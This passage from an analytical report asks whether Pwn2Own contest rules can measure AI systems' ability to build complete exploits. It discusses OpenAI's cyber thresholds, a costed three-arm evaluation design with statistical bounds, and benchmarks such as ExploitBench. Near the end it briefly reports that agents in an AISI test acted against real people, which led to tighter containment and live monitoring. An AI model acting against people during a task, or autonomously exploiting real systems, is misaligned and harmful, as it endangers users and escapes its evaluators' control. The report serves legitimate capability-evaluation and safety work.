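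An open entry seems unlikely, given the limits on eligibility, the effective ban on attacking one's own products and the obligation to hand over the exploit, all described in earlier sections. Laboratories that act responsibly towards users by reporting flaws quickly also use up their own possible entries, so they will tend to look absent from the contest. For example, OpenAI sent its 81 Firefox flaws to Mozilla, which soon began to release fixes, and a flaw that the vendor knows about can no longer earn a full prize.

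The public may also fail to recognise an AI-made entry. Xint came second in Cork, and outsiders still do not know how much its AI tools contributed. If a capable developer had a 10% chance of entering but would disclose the system's role only half the time, the chance of a disclosed AI entry would be 5%, and seeing none would lower the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.49.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

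A contest result could also bear on AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two relevant levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. According to the trade site TechInformed, a model reaches High if it can develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningfully assist complex and stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks.

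An AI-made exploit that won a browser or phone prize would fit the part about remote exploits very well. A Linux privilege escalation would not, because it requires an account on the machine.

The Critical level is more demanding. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can meet it in either of two ways:

- With nobody helping, it can find flaws of every severity and write working zero-day exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
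- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

One win would not satisfy the zero-day condition in OpenAI's definition, which requires exploits in many systems. Even winning with all five entries that the Cork rules allow might not be enough, because the definition does not say how many systems count as "many". The developer would also have to prove that nobody had intervened, and the contest does not require such proof.

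A full chain comes closer to demonstrating the condition about complete attacks. A level 4 win, in which the system received only the product's name and found its own route, would be good evidence that the condition is met. But contestants attack one product on a prepared machine, while a real attack usually also involves choosing a victim, avoiding detection and moving through a network. Security staff might notice an intruder that the browser's defences failed to stop.

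OpenAI has given considerable weight to the kind of task the contest sets. It kept GPT-5.6 below Critical because the model's strongest versions could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. It then classified Astra as Critical based on several benchmarks and the expert-led tests, including the browser chain, even though Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI regards its evaluations as a lower limit on what a model can do, so by the same reasoning a failure at the contest would not justify a lower rating.

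The contest calendar also limits how useful a public result could be for these decisions. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic use. The next Pwn2Own took place two months later, when Astra had already been on the market for more than four weeks.

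## A worked AI test built from contest rules

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new AI system can carry out complete attacks on well-defended products, and how much it helps people who can already do so. The institute could build a test from Pwn2Own's rules. The budgets, team sizes and hourly rates in the illustrative design below are assumptions unless taken from published figures.

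### The decisions in order

1. The developer hands over a fixed copy of the AI system. If it could still change the system after learning the targets, it could add expert advice on attacking them.
2. The tester draws ten products from the Berlin target list: two browsers built on different code, and one product from each other category except privilege escalation, which is only one stage of a chain. A random draw stops the developer from choosing products that suit its system.
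3. The tester names each product, and freezes its version, on the day work on it begins. Participants get a saved library of documentation instead of the open internet. Otherwise a patch could break one participant's exploit or show another where to look.
4. Each attack on a product may use up to 14 days and $40,000 of model use. Human teams may also spend up to 160 hours of work. Without these limits, the result could depend mostly on how much the developer was willing to spend.
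5. Each participant may submit one finished exploit per product, which gets the contest's three ten-minute attempts on the tester's machines. This catches exploits that work only on the machine where someone developed them.
6. An outside judge confirms each success and studies the explanation without knowing who or what made the exploit. This prevents an intended feature from passing as a flaw, and keeps the judge from being stricter with AI than with people.
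7. When the 14 days end, the tester reports every flaw to its vendor, including flaws from unfinished exploits. Waiting longer would leave users exposed, while reporting earlier could give away a flaw to the other participants. If attackers are already using a flaw, the tester should report it at once.
8. The tester publishes the plan beforehand and the result for every product afterwards, so that nobody hears only about the successes.

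The $40,000 comes from *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026), which describes how XBOW, a company that builds AI systems for security testing, broke Chrome in August by chaining three flaws. XBOW spent roughly that much on model use. AI agents searched the code and developed the exploit stages, while XBOW's researchers chose targets, redirected searches and decided which stages to join. Google paid $250,000 for the result. The team's first submission had taken two months, so practice may explain some of the later speed, and a newcomer might need a larger budget.

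A dollar limit suits a test about attackers because they have to pay for computing. Heelan (2026) argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that a group's ability to make exploits will soon depend on how many tokens (the units of text that models process) it can use over time, rather than how many hackers it employs. Prices change, so the tester should record tokens as well as dollars.

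### Three arms

The test has three arms: the AI system alone, experts alone, and experts with the AI system. Comparing the two expert arms shows how much the AI system adds to a skilled team. Comparing the AI system alone with the experts who use it shows how much the experts still add. If they add little, a shortage of experts will no longer limit attacks much.

A team cannot fairly attack the same product twice, because it would remember what it had learned. The tester could instead pair similar products and give each pair to two teams:

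| | Chrome, weeks 1 and 2 | Firefox, weeks 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Team A | With AI | Without AI |
| Team B | Without AI | With AI |

Each team works once with AI and once without, so an unusually strong team doesn't favour either arm. The AI system works alone on each product during the same two weeks. Ten products make five pairs and require ten teams. Some pairs, such as an office application and a coding agent, would be less alike than two browsers.

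A test on ten products can detect only a large difference between the expert arms. Only products that exactly one of the two teams breaks help tell the arms apart. If AI made no difference, either team would be equally likely to be the one that breaks each of these. With four such products, the teams with AI would win all of them by luck about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and with five, about 3% (0.5⁵). The smallest result that would meet the usual 5% standard is therefore five products broken only by the teams with AI and none broken only by the teams without it.

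### What ten failures would mean

Suppose the AI system alone breaks none of the ten products. If its success rate is r and the products are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − r)¹⁰. This equals 5% when r = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26, so the tester can rule out success rates above about 26% with 95% confidence. This conclusion is weak because a system that could break one product in five would still fail on all ten about 11% of the time.

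For n products, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

| Products attacked, none broken | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 28 | 10.1% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5% |

The tester needs 29 products to bring the bound below 10%, but the Berlin list provides only 27. Zero Day Initiative listed 31 targets, but three were for privilege escalation, and Chrome and Edge count as one product because they share much of their code. Adding the Pixel 10 and the iPhone 17 from the Cork list would make 29. Several of these are Microsoft products that share parts of Windows, so they are not fully independent either, and the true bound would be somewhat higher.

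The bound also applies only to the test's budget and to products like those on the list. ZDI chose its targets for a contest, so they are not a random sample of the software people use.

A single success in ten attempts would still leave the success rate uncertain, anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. But it would prove that the system can complete such an attack, which may be enough for a decision about safeguards.

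### Repeated runs on one product

If the system fails all three runs on each of ten products, it would be wrong to treat these as 30 independent failures and report a bound of 9.5%, because runs on the same product can fail for the same reason. For example, if the system cannot work out how Hyper-V handles a certain request without the source code, it will probably fail on Hyper-V in all three runs, but those failures don't show whether it could break Firefox.

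If the system either always breaks a given product or never does, the extra runs add no information about other products, and the bound stays at 26%. When runs are only partly correlated, a standard approximation divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per product and ρ is the correlation between them. With three runs per product and a correlation of 0.5, 30 runs count as about 15 independent products, which gives a bound of 18%.

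At the full budget, three runs on each of ten products would cost $1.2 million, the same as one run on each of 30. Testing 30 products would better support a claim about products in general.

Repeated runs still help measure how reliably a system can break a particular product. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview three times on each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's script engine. The model achieved full code execution on 18 of them, typically in two of the three runs. A system with a two-thirds chance of success per run would look incapable in a third of single-run tests but in only 4% of three-run tests. The tester should therefore set the number of runs in advance and still count each product once.

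Anthropic's 181 working Firefox exploits came from flaws in a single JavaScript engine, so they are strong evidence about that engine but weak evidence about other targets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows for this problem in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by resampling tasks, as well as the runs within them, to estimate uncertainty. Resampling cannot replace the bound above when there are no successes, because every resample would also contain only failures and the estimated uncertainty would be zero.

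### Costs and judge days

The estimate below assumes that everyone uses the full budget and that experts and judges cost $150 an hour.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model use, AI alone | 10 × $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Model use, experts with AI | 10 × $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Expert time, both human arms | 20 × 160 hours × $150 | $480,000 |
| Judges | 37.5 days × 8 hours × $150 | $45,000 |
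| **Total** | | **$1,325,000** |

The judges would see at most 30 exploits, one from each arm for each product. The contest allows 30 minutes for attempts, and set-up would take another half hour, so 30 exploits would take 30 hours. With two judges present, that is 7.5 judge days. If half the exploits work and each takes two days to study, the review adds 30 days. The two days are a guess, and a difficult chain could take much longer.

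For a similar sum, about $1.2 million including judges, the institute could run the AI system alone on 29 products. The institute has to decide whether it cares more about how often the system succeeds or how much the system helps experts.

The limit of one exploit per product keeps the judges' work manageable. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws within 30 hours. If the AI arm produced a similar number, the judges would still examine only one exploit, but the tester would have to check and report all the flaws. The estimate excludes this work, machines and administration.

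Tests that start from known flaws are far cheaper. Mythos Preview's runs in ExploitBench cost an average of $204, so three runs on all 41 flaws cost about $25,000, less than the model budget for one product here. The model received a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it did not have to search for flaws, and it had to attack only the script engine.

### What evaluators already do

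Several recent benchmarks use parts of the contest's rules. ExploitBench keeps the script engine's normal defences on and checks results automatically against values that change each time. An exploit must pass all three rounds of a check, while a contest entry has to succeed only once in three attempts.

ExploitBench also has three arms, but none includes people. One runs the bare model, one adds automatic prompts when the model gets stuck or stops early, and one uses the software that the model's developer supplies. With the prompts, GPT-5.5 could turn 22 flaws into basic control of the engine's memory, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro could do so with only 8, down from 16. The fixed copy that a developer hands over should therefore include the software around the model.

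Lee and Brumley limited each run to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. They argue that a spending limit penalises expensive models and a time limit penalises models on slow servers. Limiting turns makes sense for comparing models, although an attacker has to deal with both the prices and the delays.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of software, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The AI system has two hours to capture a secret flag. A second AI system then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Success rates fell substantially with the defences on, so only those results are comparable with a contest.

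KEX-bench, the benchmark in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), uses real Linux and Windows kernels. It tests only five intermediate steps toward a full exploit, such as gaining a particular kind of access to kernel memory, and checks each by inspecting the kernel directly.

AI labs and governments use these benchmarks too. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 models did better on ExploitGym when they reasoned longer, which is another reason to state the budget. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, used ExploitBench to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 and gave 95% confidence intervals, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

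AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest range so far, which has stronger security controls than earlier ones and no deliberately planted attack route. Both models solved it in every completed run, without human help. As in the contest, AISI set the outcome but not the route.

| Contest rule | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | Zero Energy |
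|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws are unknown | No | No, and the model sees the patch | AISI planted no route |
| Defences are on | In some tests | Yes | Stronger than in earlier ranges |
| The attack is complete | One component | One component | Yes, on a simulated network |
| The result is checked by demonstration | Secret flag | Changing values | The range has to be solved |

OpenAI's browser test of GPT-6 Astra is the closest match to the AI-alone arm, but it covered only one browser, and OpenAI's own experts judged the result.

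Evaluators already limit and record development budgets more thoroughly than the contest does, but they could still borrow its difficult targets. Astra has solved all of ExploitBench, and AISI found that without a token limit, the models it tested succeeded too often on its shorter tasks for it to estimate their limits. Vendors make the products on a contest list harder to attack with every round of fixes, so evaluators would not have to build new problems themselves.

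### Contest entrants as a human baseline

The tester in this design recruits teams and assigns them products. Ordinary contest entrants may be a poor standard for human ability, because they choose their own targets and rarely appear without an exploit.

Recruitment only partly solves the problem. The best exploit developers may earn more elsewhere, and some recruits may already know about flaws in the products being tested. The tester could require a record of successful work on similar products and exclude flaws that a team found before the test, but the teams would still not represent experts in general.

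Time is a bigger difficulty. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a Chrome chain would have taken four people six to nine months. At 160 hours a month, that is 3,840 to 5,760 hours, or $576,000 to $864,000 at the assumed rate. A team with 160 hours would have 3% to 4% of that time and would almost certainly fail without AI. XBOW has an interest in making AI look fast, but even if the estimate is five times too high, 160 hours would not be enough.

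The expert-alone arm therefore measures what these teams can do in two weeks, which is the right baseline for judging how much AI helps over the same period. It does not measure the limit of human ability. AISI has found human baselines hard to collect even for much shorter tasks. It has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite, and has only a few expert times for the six longest, which take 8 to 12 hours.

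Contest results can still help testers interpret an AI system's failure. If a contestant broke the same version of the product, a route existed and the AI system missed it. If nobody has broken that version, the failure is harder to interpret because there may have been no usable route.

### The danger of creating new exploits

The test could produce up to 30 working exploits for products that people are using. Reporting every flaw reduces the danger and may leave users safer than if nobody had looked. Pwn2Own also accepts the risk of creating working exploits so that flaws get reported.

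This reply depends on vendors issuing patches, and they have more and more to fix. The number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures quoted by The Hacker News. The tester should ask vendors beforehand whether they can handle the reports, and leave out products whose vendors cannot. The tester should also restrict access to the exploits and logs, and keep them out of training data for other models.

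The AI system itself needs containment. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter internet controls and live monitoring, which AISI introduced after agents in one of its tests acted against real people.

The tester can also avoid creating unnecessary exploits by starting with known flaws, or with a benchmark such as KEX-bench that stops short of a complete exploit. A system that cannot exploit flaws when given their descriptions and patches is unlikely to find new ones and join them into a chain. The full test is worth the risk only for systems that do well on these tests.
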